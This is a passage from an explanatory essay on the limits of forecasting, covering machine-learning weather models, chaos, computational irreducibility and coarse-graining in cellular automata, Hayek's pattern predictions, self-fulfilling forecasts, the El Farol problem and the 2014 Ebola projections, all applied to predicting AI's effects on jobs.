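Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the weather that the forecasts were meant to predict. It is unclear whether the adjusted starting states were closer to the truth. If they were, they should have improved other models' forecasts too, so Vonich and Hakim tried the same states in Pangu-Weather, a different neural network. The improvement was largest on day four, when error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Part of the gap has technical causes. For example, GraphCast starts from two snapshots of the atmosphere taken six hours apart,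 while Pangu-Weather can use only one.

Palmer had already warned that such networks do not reproduce the butterfly effect. He cites an experiment in which Selz and Craig made the starting differences between pairs of forecasts a thousand times smaller. In physics-based models, the small-scale differences then grew rapidly, but in Pangu-Weather they did not. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, which includes all the small scales. This answers Palmer only if the adjustments repaired errors in the starting state, and their next paper makes that doubtful.

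*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026) kept the starting state fixed and fitted a small correction to the weather model GraphCast, separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced error over ten days by 76%. Adjusting the starting state instead reduced it by 79%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. Adjusting either the model or the starting state can therefore compensate for errors in the other, so a good fit does not show which error the adjustment corrected.

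Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models, and otherwise changed only GraphCast. Without this check, the adjusted starting states had reduced error by 79% in GraphCast and 14% in Pangu-Weather. With it, they reduced error by 31% and 21%. Much of the original gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. Vonich and Hakim are now unsure whether their 30-day forecasts are evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than two weeks. When they allowed a separate correction to the model for each day of the forecast, error fell by 87%, but they warn that this much freedom makes the corrections more likely to merely fit one stretch of history. Anyone who tunes a model of a society until it reproduces the past runs the same risk.

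### Errors in the rules

Meteorologists had suspected long before this that their models were at fault. *Role of the metric in forecast error growth* (Orrell, 2002) cites work which found that faults in the model contribute more to forecast error than chaos does when error is measured as a difference in total energy.

Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that a slightly wrong rule can ruin even a forecast made in probabilities. In their example, a forecaster predicts the fish population in a pond with the rule 4u, where u = x(1 − x) and x is the current population on a scale from 0 to 1. The true rule is 3.92u + 0.32u². The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. If both start at 0.3, the forecast after eight steps is 0.45 and the true value is 0.35. After ten steps, the forecast is 0.04 and the true value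 is 0.35 again.

Weather forecasters deal with an uncertain starting state by running their model from a set of slightly different starting states. This works only if the model's rule is right. Frigg and colleagues found that a model with the wrong rule soon assigns high probabilities to the wrong outcomes, and someone who offers bets at the resulting odds can go bankrupt.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019) reply in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that one such example does not show that the problem is common. Frigg and colleagues also relied on mathematical results about systems whose long-run behaviour changes in kind when their equations change slightly. Nabergall and colleagues object that these results do not show how quickly a forecast goes wrong, which forecasters need to know.

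The fish example supports them on this point. The wrong rule adds a small error at each step, and that error then doubles like any other. A rule ten times closer to the truth would extend the forecast by about three steps, just as a tenfold better starting value would. But an error in the rule is harder to notice. Running the same model many times shows how much uncertainty in the starting state affects the forecast, but every run uses the same faulty rule. To find the fault, the forecaster needs a different model or new outcomes to check against.

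### Two experiments with people

An analyst can't simply calculate a Lyapunov exponent for a labour market, because nobody has equations for a society that are as good as those for the atmosphere, and because people change the rules they follow. She can still ask whether a nearly identical society would have turned out differently.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website popular with teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs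 appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top.

In both experiments, seeing other people's choices made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less popular. It also made success harder to predict, because the same song did well in some worlds and badly in others. Both effects were stronger with the sorted list. The best songs, judged by the choices of listeners who couldn't see anyone else's, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. The songs in between could rank almost anywhere. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007), Watts gives the example of a song that ranked 26th among the independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

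Groups of listeners always differ somewhat by chance. Salganik and colleagues measured how much by comparing random groups of independent listeners, and found that the worlds differed from one another by more. The extra difference must have come from people copying each other, so no amount of data on the songs or on people's private tastes could have predicted it. The early downloads acted like small errors that feedback enlarges, although the experiment did not show that they grew exponentially. Real markets also have advertising and critics, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. In all eight worlds, however, success was more unequal than among the independent listeners, and a forecaster could have predicted this pattern without being able to name the winner.

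*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well researchers could predict individual lives. The data came from a study of 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the family would suffer material hardship, be evicted, or have a caregiver who lost a job or took job training. The teams saw the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their final predictions on other families, whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

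The score was calculated with the skill formula used earlier, with the average outcome as the baseline. The best models had a skill of about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including job loss. Simple models with four predictors, chosen by an expert, did almost as well. The teams used very different methods but made large errors for the same families.

These results show that individual lives can be hard to predict even with a lot of data and modern machine learning, but they don't show that lives are chaotic. The survey may have missed what mattered most, 4,242 families may have been too few for the models to learn from, or something unforeseeable may have happened when the children were between nine and 15. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2024) separates the error that data on more families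 would remove from the error that would remain even with unlimited families and the same variables. The remaining error doesn't establish sensitivity to small differences, because unmeasured variables could also cause it.

### Telling sensitivity from a lack of data

The way error changes with lead time is a first clue to whether small errors are growing or important data are missing. If small errors are growing, forecasts should be good at short lead times and get worse at a rate that depends on the size of the error. If important data are missing, forecasts may be poor from the start. The Challenge tested only predictions from age nine to 15, so its results could not distinguish these cases. Predictions for age ten, 11 and so on would have shown more of how error changed with lead time.

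An analyst can also vary the amount of data, fitting the model to a quarter of the cases, then half, then all of them, and testing it each time on separate cases. If accuracy is still rising at the end, more cases will probably help. If it has levelled off, she can add new variables or measure the old ones more precisely. If each tenfold gain in precision then extends the forecast horizon by about the same amount, the system is probably sensitive to its starting state.

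With a simulation, she can slightly change the starting state and see whether the runs diverge, as Zhang and colleagues did. This tests only the model, so she should repeat it with a model built differently. Comparing real towns or firms that started out alike is harder, because they may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Trials of AI tools could solve this problem by randomly assigning workers to several separate groups, giving every group the same tools, and letting each develop its own habits. If these groups ended up much further apart than groups whose members had no contact with one another, small early differences would be the likely reason.

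Finally, a forecast can lose its skill even when starting errors shrink. In the simple growth series discussed earlier, an error in the starting value fades along with the deviation. New shocks, rather than chaos or poor measurement, limit that forecast.

The employment ratio probably behaves more like that series than the fish. If it keeps 95% of a deviation each quarter, an error of 0.2 percentage points in today's ratio would shrink to about 0.09 points after sixteen quarters, so a more accurate count of today's jobs would hardly narrow the range for December 2030. Evidence on how AI changes hiring could narrow it more. Which firms or cities gain the jobs, however, may well depend on small early differences.

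## Choosing the level of detail at which to predict

Small early differences may affect which firms gain jobs even if they don't affect the national total, so a forecaster's accuracy depends partly on how much detail she tries to predict. Predicting in detail can also take a lot of computation. Even with perfect data and exact rules, working out what a system will do may take as many steps as the system itself takes. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many natural systems are like this in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) and *A New Kind of Science* (2002). The main reply is that forecasters rarely need the full detail, and that a coarser description of the same process sometimes follows a simple rule of its own.

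### Two rules worked out by hand

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight new colours as a binary number. This is rule 110:

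| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from one black cell in a white row, it gives:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

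Rule 128 is much easier to predict. It makes a cell black only if the cell and both its neighbours were black, so a block of black cells loses one cell at each end per step. We can therefore calculate that a block of 1,001 cells will have 1,001 − 2 × 400 = 201 cells left after 400 steps, without working through the steps in between. Wolfram compares rules like this to the orbit of an idealised planet, where a formula gives the position at any date. Predicting step 1,000,000 instead of step 1,000 with a formula means doing arithmetic with slightly longer numbers, while simulating every step takes a thousand times as many steps.

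### What Wolfram argued and what Cook proved

According to Wolfram, a computer can take a shortcut in predicting a system only if it performs more sophisticated calculations than the system does. But some systems with very simple rules are universal, meaning that with the right starting pattern they can carry out any calculation a computer can. Wolfram expects that no physical machine can do more than that. If he is right, no general method can predict a universal system faster than the system runs, because the system could run the method too, and the method would then have to predict itself faster than it runs.

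Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that rule 110 is universal, and Cook (2004) proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Richard (2008) gave a proof that avoids much of Cook's long case-by-case reasoning. Because rule 110 is universal, no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether a certain moving structure will ever appear.

Some of rule 110's behaviour is predictable despite the proof. The proof requires a starting row with patterns that repeat forever to the left and right, and, as Esolang's *Rule 110* notes, nobody knows whether the rule is also universal from a finite pattern such as the single black cell above. The width of the pattern that grows from that cell is easy to predict. The combination 001 always produces a black cell, so the left edge moves left by one cell per step. A black cell with a white cell to its right always stays black, so the right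 edge stays where it is. After a million steps, the pattern will be 1,000,001 cells wide.

The rest of Wolfram's case is mostly conjecture. In *A New Kind of Science*, he "strongly" suspected that every automaton with moving, colliding structures like those of rule 110 is universal. For automata whose patterns look random, he only expected irreducibility. In his 1985 paper, he argued that irreducible problems are common, and his main support was that scientists study many systems only by simulation or exhaustive search. He admitted that the known ways of building universal computers out of physical systems were arcane, and that irreducible problems would be rare if they arose only there. By 2002 he claimed there can be "no easy theory for almost any behavior that seems to us complex".

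Nobody has proved that human societies are irreducible in Wolfram's sense, so anyone who cites irreducibility as the reason nobody can forecast AI's effects is relying on an analogy. A society contains computers, so some questions about it, such as what a particular program will eventually print, are as hard as any computation. That doesn't show that predicting the unemployment rate is equally hard. Wolfram suspects that human thought is often irreducible too, but even if he is right, totals over millions of people could still follow simple rules. His argument also concerns systems with a fixed rule, whereas people change the rules they follow.

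### How irreducibility differs from chaos and randomness

A forecaster cannot predict a chaotic system far ahead because she cannot measure its starting state exactly. In the cellular automaton rule 110, each cell is either black or white, so she can copy the starting row without error, but she may still have to compute every step to find a later row.

A system can also be chaotic and have a shortcut. The rule 4x(1 − x) from the previous section doubles an angle θ at each step, so

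x after t steps = sin²(2^t · θ)

This formula gives step 1,000 directly, but to use it she needs the starting angle to about a thousand binary digits, and no measurement is that precise.

Irreducibility is also different from randomness. Rule 110 involves no chance, so two runs from the same row always agree. More computing power helps us predict rule 110 but not a fair coin. If we know the rules and have a fast enough computer, we can simulate an irreducible process faster than it happens.

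### A simple rule at a larger scale

Wolfram ended his 1985 paper by conceding that people might still find questions that simpler computations can answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such questions systematically. They object that the pessimistic argument assumes a forecaster wants infinite precision, which physicists usually don't. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. The individual paths of its roughly 10²⁵ molecules become unpredictable after a few collisions, but its pressure and temperature follow simple laws.

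Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables and follows its own rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks of N and assigned a symbol to each possible block, with some blocks sharing a symbol. They then checked whether the row of symbols obeyed a rule of its own. For every starting row, running the old rule for N steps and then coarse-graining had to give the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule for one step.

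Rule 146 shows how this can work. Its patterns look random. A cell becomes black if it and both neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were. Here is a short example, with only white cells beyond the edges:

| Step of rule 146 | Cells, in blocks of three | Coarse row |
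|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 100 011 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 010 101 111 100 000 | |
| 3 | 000 000 111 010 000 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The coarse row has changed exactly as it would in one step of rule 128, the rule with the easy formula. This happens because under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells one step earlier. So no new runs of three or more black cells form, and existing ones lose a cell at each end per step, regardless of the other cells.

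Coarse-graining doesn't make the fine detail any easier to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld show that changing a few cells inside a mixed block can cause differences that spread without limit, but the coarse description leaves these differences out. Coarse-graining can therefore work even when small differences keep spreading, as long as they never affect the quantity of interest.

Even a natural coarse description can fail. Suppose we count a block of three cells as black when most of its cells are black. Then 111 111 111 and 011 011 011 both become three black blocks. After three steps of rule 146, the middle block is black in the first case and white in the second. No rule for the coarse row can predict both results, because the description leaves out details that affect the blocks' later colors.

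### What the 256 rules showed

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. They did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. The count of 240 dates from 2004 and may not be final, since researchers have worked on better search methods, as in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020).

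That number makes the answer to Wolfram look stronger than it is, because most of the 256 rules, including rule 146, are not known to be irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible, and the only predictable rule they could turn it into was trivial. They gave the block 01010 the symbol 1 and all other blocks the symbol 0. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the coarse row contains only 0s from its first step onward. This correctly predicts something about an irreducible system, but only that one pattern will not come back. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes rule 110 as becoming "a much simpler predictable system", which makes the result sound more useful than it was.

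Their better examples come from outside the 256 rules. In one, each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but you can predict the digits alone by subtraction. The example is contrived, but it proves that an irreducible system can have a nontrivial predictable part. In the longer paper *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld added a universal automaton with 14 colours. After filling in some entries that its designers had left open, they could reduce it to four unchanging symbols that track three kinds of lasting structure.

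The longer paper also has an example closer to social life: rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic. Each black cell is a car, which moves right if the next cell is empty. If each block of two cells is labelled by whether it contains no cars, one car or two, the labels follow their own rule. They roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A forecaster can follow a jam at this level without knowing which cars are in it.

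Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which levels of description follow a rule, and the observer chooses among them. They argue that almost every automaton has such a level at a large enough scale, because the large-scale rule contains no more information than the small-scale rule that generates it. They have numerical evidence for this but no proof, and the evidence comes from automata whose rules never change. It gives forecasters a reason to look for a predictable level in a society, but they may not find a useful one.

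### Hayek's pattern predictions

The economist Friedrich Hayek had reached a similar position by a different argument. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he borrowed Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganised and organised complexity. Where complexity is unorganised, data on how often the elements have certain properties can replace information about each one. A market has organised complexity, so outcomes also depend on how particular people are connected and what each of them knows, and no observer can collect all those facts. Hayek thought that once someone had the facts, a computer could easily derive the prediction. For Wolfram, the difficulty is the computation, which remains even when the forecaster has all the facts. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, finds a further problem implied by Hayek's work: even with complete data, the theory may leave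 out too much to give a full explanation.

According to Hayek, we can still make pattern predictions, which leave out the individual elements. He had already used the term in his essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964). His example is a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict who will win, we would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment. But someone who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one they are playing, and so what kinds of action to expect and what kinds not to. If she thinks the game is football, she can predict that the forwards won't carry the ball into the goal in their hands, and if they do and the goal counts, she was wrong about the game.

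Hayek insisted that such predictions can be refuted, including those of his own theory of unemployment. He believed that extensive unemployment arises when the distribution of workers among industries doesn't match the distribution of demand. Economists can't use this theory to work out which wages would restore the balance, but he said it would be false if a general rise in wages, with a constant money supply, were not followed by unemployment.

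That condition is clear but hard to use. Money supplies rarely stay constant, and Hayek says in the same lecture that economists cannot measure how far actual wages are from the ones that would balance the market. A defender of the theory could therefore explain away many apparent failures. A pattern prediction is easier to refute if its conditions occur and someone records the quantities it mentions. Pattern predictions can also be quite exact. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to the 1964 essay, points out that chaos theory predicts patterns of behaviour and can still specify where orderly behaviour gives way to disorder, a claim researchers can test as sharply as a point prediction. The equivalent for a labour market would be a claim about how fast demand must shift between occupations before unemployment starts to rise.

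### Two claims about AI and jobs

Even a refutable pattern prediction may seem too vague to act on. A finance minister has to put a number in the budget, and Hayek himself called pattern predictions a "second best". Whether they are enough depends on the claim and the decision.

One testable claim, based on the simulation by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, is that among US occupations equally exposed to AI, long-term unemployment will rise more by 2030 where workers have fewer other occupations to move to. Before the period begins, an analyst can fix the exposure scores, use records of past job changes to count the available moves, and divide occupations with similar exposure into those with many moves and those with few. The claim fails if, by 2030, long-term unemployment has risen equally in both groups, or more in the group with many moves. The analyst also has to state in advance how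 far demand must have shifted away from exposed occupations for the test to count, since the claim doesn't cover a future in which AI hardly affects demand.

A government with enough money to retrain workers in 50 occupations could use this claim to choose the occupations without knowing the unemployment rate in 2030. The finance minister could not use it to decide how much to set aside for unemployment benefits. That depends on how many people lose their jobs, so she needs a range. The claim is therefore too vague for decisions that depend on an amount, but not for those that depend only on which group will be worse off.

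No employment figures could refute the prediction that "workers who adapt to AI will keep their jobs, and those who do not will lose them," even though it sounds like practical advice. Unless someone defines adapting beforehand, losing a job will itself count as proof that the worker failed to adapt. If adapting meant, say, completing a particular training course by the end of 2027, the prediction could be tested and might turn out to be false.

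Hayek concluded from the limits of prediction that governments should act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, and not like craftsmen, who shape every detail. His argument counts against plans that require knowing the right wage or the right number of workers for each trade, but much less against unemployment insurance, which works without anyone predicting who will need it.

### Finding a level that is both predictable and useful

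The choice of level should start from the decision the prediction is meant to inform. Xu and colleagues give the example of farmers who need weather forecasts to be right 80% of the time. If forecasters can achieve this only up to ten days ahead, spending a lot on monthly forecasts would be pointless for these farmers. Similarly, to choose a level of detail, an analyst can list the outcomes that would lead to different choices and look for the coarsest description that still distinguishes them. For the retraining programme, that description has to separate occupations but not individual workers.

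She then has to check whether the description follows a stable rule. With real data, she can adapt the test that the majority count failed for rule 146 by finding past cases that look alike at the chosen level and checking whether they turned out alike. By this test, the number of job vacancies isn't enough to predict unemployment. The Beveridge curve shows that it also matters whether the economy is shrinking or recovering.

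The match has to be exact in an automaton but can only be approximate in a society, so the analyst has to judge whether the remaining differences are small enough for the decision at hand. She should also check that the rule held in several periods, preferably including one of rapid technological change. A relation that has lasted for thirty years may depend on conditions that AI will alter, and so may an extrapolated trend in AI's own capabilities.

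Averages tend to be predictable for longer than finer details, as in weather forecasting, but they can hide changes that matter. A national employment ratio that stays at 59% could hide large losses among young office workers and equal gains among builders. Outcomes for individuals, however, can be very hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, even the best models predicted individual job losses only slightly better than using the average as the prediction. Sometimes no level will be both predictable and useful, and the analyst should then say so instead of offering a reliable forecast of something that doesn't matter to the decision.

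For employment in 2030, a promising level between the nation and the individual worker is groups of occupations that have similar exposure to AI and whose workers have similar chances of moving elsewhere. A forecast at this level can show which groups are likely to do worse than others, and the data for 2030 could prove it wrong. It does not give the employment ratio for December 2030.

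## Checking whether a forecast will change what it forecasts

A forecast of which occupations AI will hit hardest could turn out wrong partly because people act on it. Students might avoid those occupations and governments might retrain the people in them, so that fewer people lose their jobs than the forecast implied. Such a forecast is called self-negating. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer, which helped to spread the labour movement that slowed both trends. Other forecasts help to bring about what they describe. Merton called these self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, and gave the example of a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, which leads depositors to withdraw their money until it does.

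The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) that public economic forecasts cannot be right, because people react to them. If a forecaster adjusted her figure for the expected reaction, people would react to the adjusted figure, and she would have to adjust it again, without end.

### When a published forecast can be correct

Two papers answered this argument in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon, who wrote about election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains how both looked for a figure that is still correct after people have reacted to it. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the outcome once people have read it, the forecaster needs a P for which

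R(P) = P

Such a figure exists if the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose 100 people decide every Thursday whether to go to a bar, and a newspaper forecasts how many will come. A forecast of 0 can't be too high, and a forecast of 100 can't be too low. If attendance changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast from 0 to 100 must therefore be exactly right. For example, if attendance is 90 minus half the forecast, 70 people come when the newspaper publishes 40, 50 come when it publishes 80, and 60 come when it publishes 60.

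Now suppose all 100 people come when the forecast is below 60 and all stay at home when it is 60 or more, so no forecast can be correct. This requires everyone to have the same cut-off. If the cut-offs are spread between 45 and 75, attendance falls gradually as the forecast rises, and some forecast will be correct, at least to within a few people. A correct forecast is therefore usually possible when a large and varied group responds to it, but may not be when a single powerful reader does, such as a government whose law releases emergency funds once forecast unemployment passes a fixed level.

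Even when a correct figure exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. To do so she has to know R, which includes how far people will believe her, and Palacio-Vera doubts that forecasters can ever know this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, adds that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

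Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If nearly everyone copies the others and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even if the forecaster has no correct theory of what would have happened without it. A correct forecast of a bank run may therefore be evidence of the forecaster's influence but little evidence that she understands banks.

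### Publishing last week's figure

A newspaper that doesn't know how readers react could simply publish last week's attendance as this week's forecast. Whether this works depends on the reaction slope, the change in attendance for each extra person in the forecast. The slope was −0.5 in the first example. With a slope of −1.5, attendance is 150 minus 1.5 times the forecast, within the limits of 0 and 100, and 60 is again the correct figure. If the newspaper starts by publishing 52, attendance develops as follows (rounded to whole people):

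| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope −0.5 | 64 | 58 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Slope −1.5 | 72 | 42 | 87 | 20 | 100 | 0 |

The error halves each week with the weaker reaction, but with the stronger one it grows by half each week until the bar alternates between full and empty. The newspaper could prevent this growth by moving its forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest attendance, which would halve the error every week even with a slope of −1.5.

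Engineers do much the same as the newspaper when they retrain a machine-learning model on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model, it uses data that its earlier predictions helped produce.

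Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on one stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes. The model minimises an error measure whose smallest curvature is γ, and β limits how fast the slope of that measure can change as the model or the data change. For the squared error of a single number, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be less than 1. In the bar example, ε is the size of the reaction slope, 0.5 or 1.5, and the theorem matches the table. When ε is too large, retraining can fail to settle.

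The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction. In the bar example, a forecast of 60 would have to bring 60 people no matter how often the newspaper had been wrong. The assumption fails if readers learn to distrust the newspaper.

When a forecast is self-fulfilling, the usual score can reward exaggeration, so a stable forecast, one that remains correct once published, does not always have the smallest expected error. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the published forecast is 50%, and each ten points added to the forecast raise the chance by one point. A forecaster who publishes 72.2% is right, because her forecast makes the chance 72.2%. If she publishes 75%, the chance is only 72.5%, but her expected Brier score improves slightly, from 0.2006 to 0.2000, because she has made the event a little more certain.

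Perdomo's later paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), claims that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data. This is consistent with the example of the bar where everyone has the same cut-off, because "accurate" here means that a chosen set of tests can't distinguish the forecasts from the real outcomes. Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can be of very little use. If the newspaper published 59 on a random 60% of nights and 60 on the others, attendance would average 60, close to the average forecast, but the forecast would be wrong by at least 41 people every night.

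### Forecasters who compete with one another

In these examples, one newspaper makes the forecast, but in 1994 the economist Brian Arthur modeled what happens when everyone makes their own. He named the model after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Each of 100 people wants to go to the bar only if fewer than 60 go. They decide at the same time without consulting one another, knowing only how many came in earlier weeks.

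Arthur gave each simulated person a handful of forecasting rules from a large pool. One rule might predict the same attendance as last week, another the average of the last four weeks, and another 100 minus last week's attendance. Each person uses whichever of their rules has been most accurate so far, and goes if it predicts fewer than 60 people. Everyone then learns the actual attendance and updates the accuracy record of all their rules, including the ones they didn't use.

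A forecasting rule stops working when too many people trust it. If most people's best rule predicts an attendance of 40, most of them come, the prediction turns out far too low, and some of them switch to another rule. As *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* explains, the situation forces people's expectations to differ. In Arthur's simulations, attendance kept fluctuating around an average of about 60, while individuals kept changing their rules.

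Attendance could average 60 with small fluctuations or enormous ones. The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang made these fluctuations easier to study in 1997 with the minority game. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* points out that this game is essentially the bar problem with room for half the people. An odd number of players, N, each choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. Each player has a few fixed tables that specify a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides, and uses the table that would have won most often.

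The usual measure of fluctuations is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the difference between the numbers on the two sides and N is the number of players. If all players tossed coins, it would be 1. When many players remember only a few rounds, they often hold similar tables and switch sides together, so the measure rises far above 1. With a longer memory, the tables are more varied and the measure can fall below 1, which means selfish players without any plan coordinate better than chance. With a very long memory, it returns to about 1. *Shedding light on El Farol* shows that these results carry over to the bar, provided people's rules are consistent with one another.

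How strongly a population overreacts can therefore depend on how varied its forecasts are. If millions of job seekers asked the same few AI systems which career to choose, they might crowd into the same occupations. Takata and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, had 20 language-model agents play a version of the game in which they could move around and talk to one another. The agents formed groups, and attendance fluctuated slightly above the threshold. But *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) notes that the study did not systematically compare these results with mathematical baselines or try models of different sizes. It is still unclear whether such agents crowd together more than people or coin-tossers do.

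### When a policy changes the pattern

People react to policies as well as to forecasts, so a forecast can go wrong even if nobody outside the government has read it. In what became known as the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relations found in past data depend on what people expected of policy at the time, so they may change when the policy does. In older data, for example, higher inflation often accompanied lower unemployment. If a government relied on this relation and raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages, and the extra jobs would disappear.

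The simulation of automation by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues has the same weakness, because its routes between occupations are fixed. If a government used the results to choose 50 occupations for retraining, the programme would open new routes, and workers in other occupations might delay changing jobs in the hope of joining it. Lucas's remedy was to model people's goals and constraints, which should change less than their habits. But this helps only if modellers also know how people form their expectations, which is rare.

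### The Ebola projections of 2014

People may have proved a 2014 forecast of the West African Ebola epidemic wrong by reacting to it, and the case is unusually well documented. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, which Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues published for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that September, fitted a simple epidemic model to cases reported up to late August. It projected that if nobody took additional measures or changed their behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported ones. The whole epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*.

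CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the projection with the count on 27 December. The following table adds the check that Meltzer and colleagues made in September, about two weeks after their data ended:

| | Projected for mid-September | Reported | Projected for 27 December | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 2,618 | 2,407 | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 1,505 | 1,620 | 7,600 | 9,409 |

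CDC's modellers believe the world avoided the worst outcome. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that the projection helped persuade US officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. By March 2015, ten countries had provided about $2.2 billion. The original paper had also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings with a low risk of transmission by late December.

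However, the published projection did not start the decline in Liberia. CDC published it on 26 September, after weekly cases there had peaked at about 600 in the middle of the month. Most of the country's treatment units also came too late to start the decline, as *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic* points out. The aid may still have made cases fall faster.

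People had been reacting to the disease itself. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* fitted a model to the June and July cases in one of the first Liberian counties affected. Even with more treatment beds, half of the simulations predicted at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November, a large overestimate. When the model allowed for people gradually becoming more aware of the disease, it fitted the weekly cases very well, but adding an element to a model often improves the fit, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* estimates that expanding the county's treatment centre from 10 beds to 100 also contributed strongly to the decline in cases and may have saved hundreds of lives.

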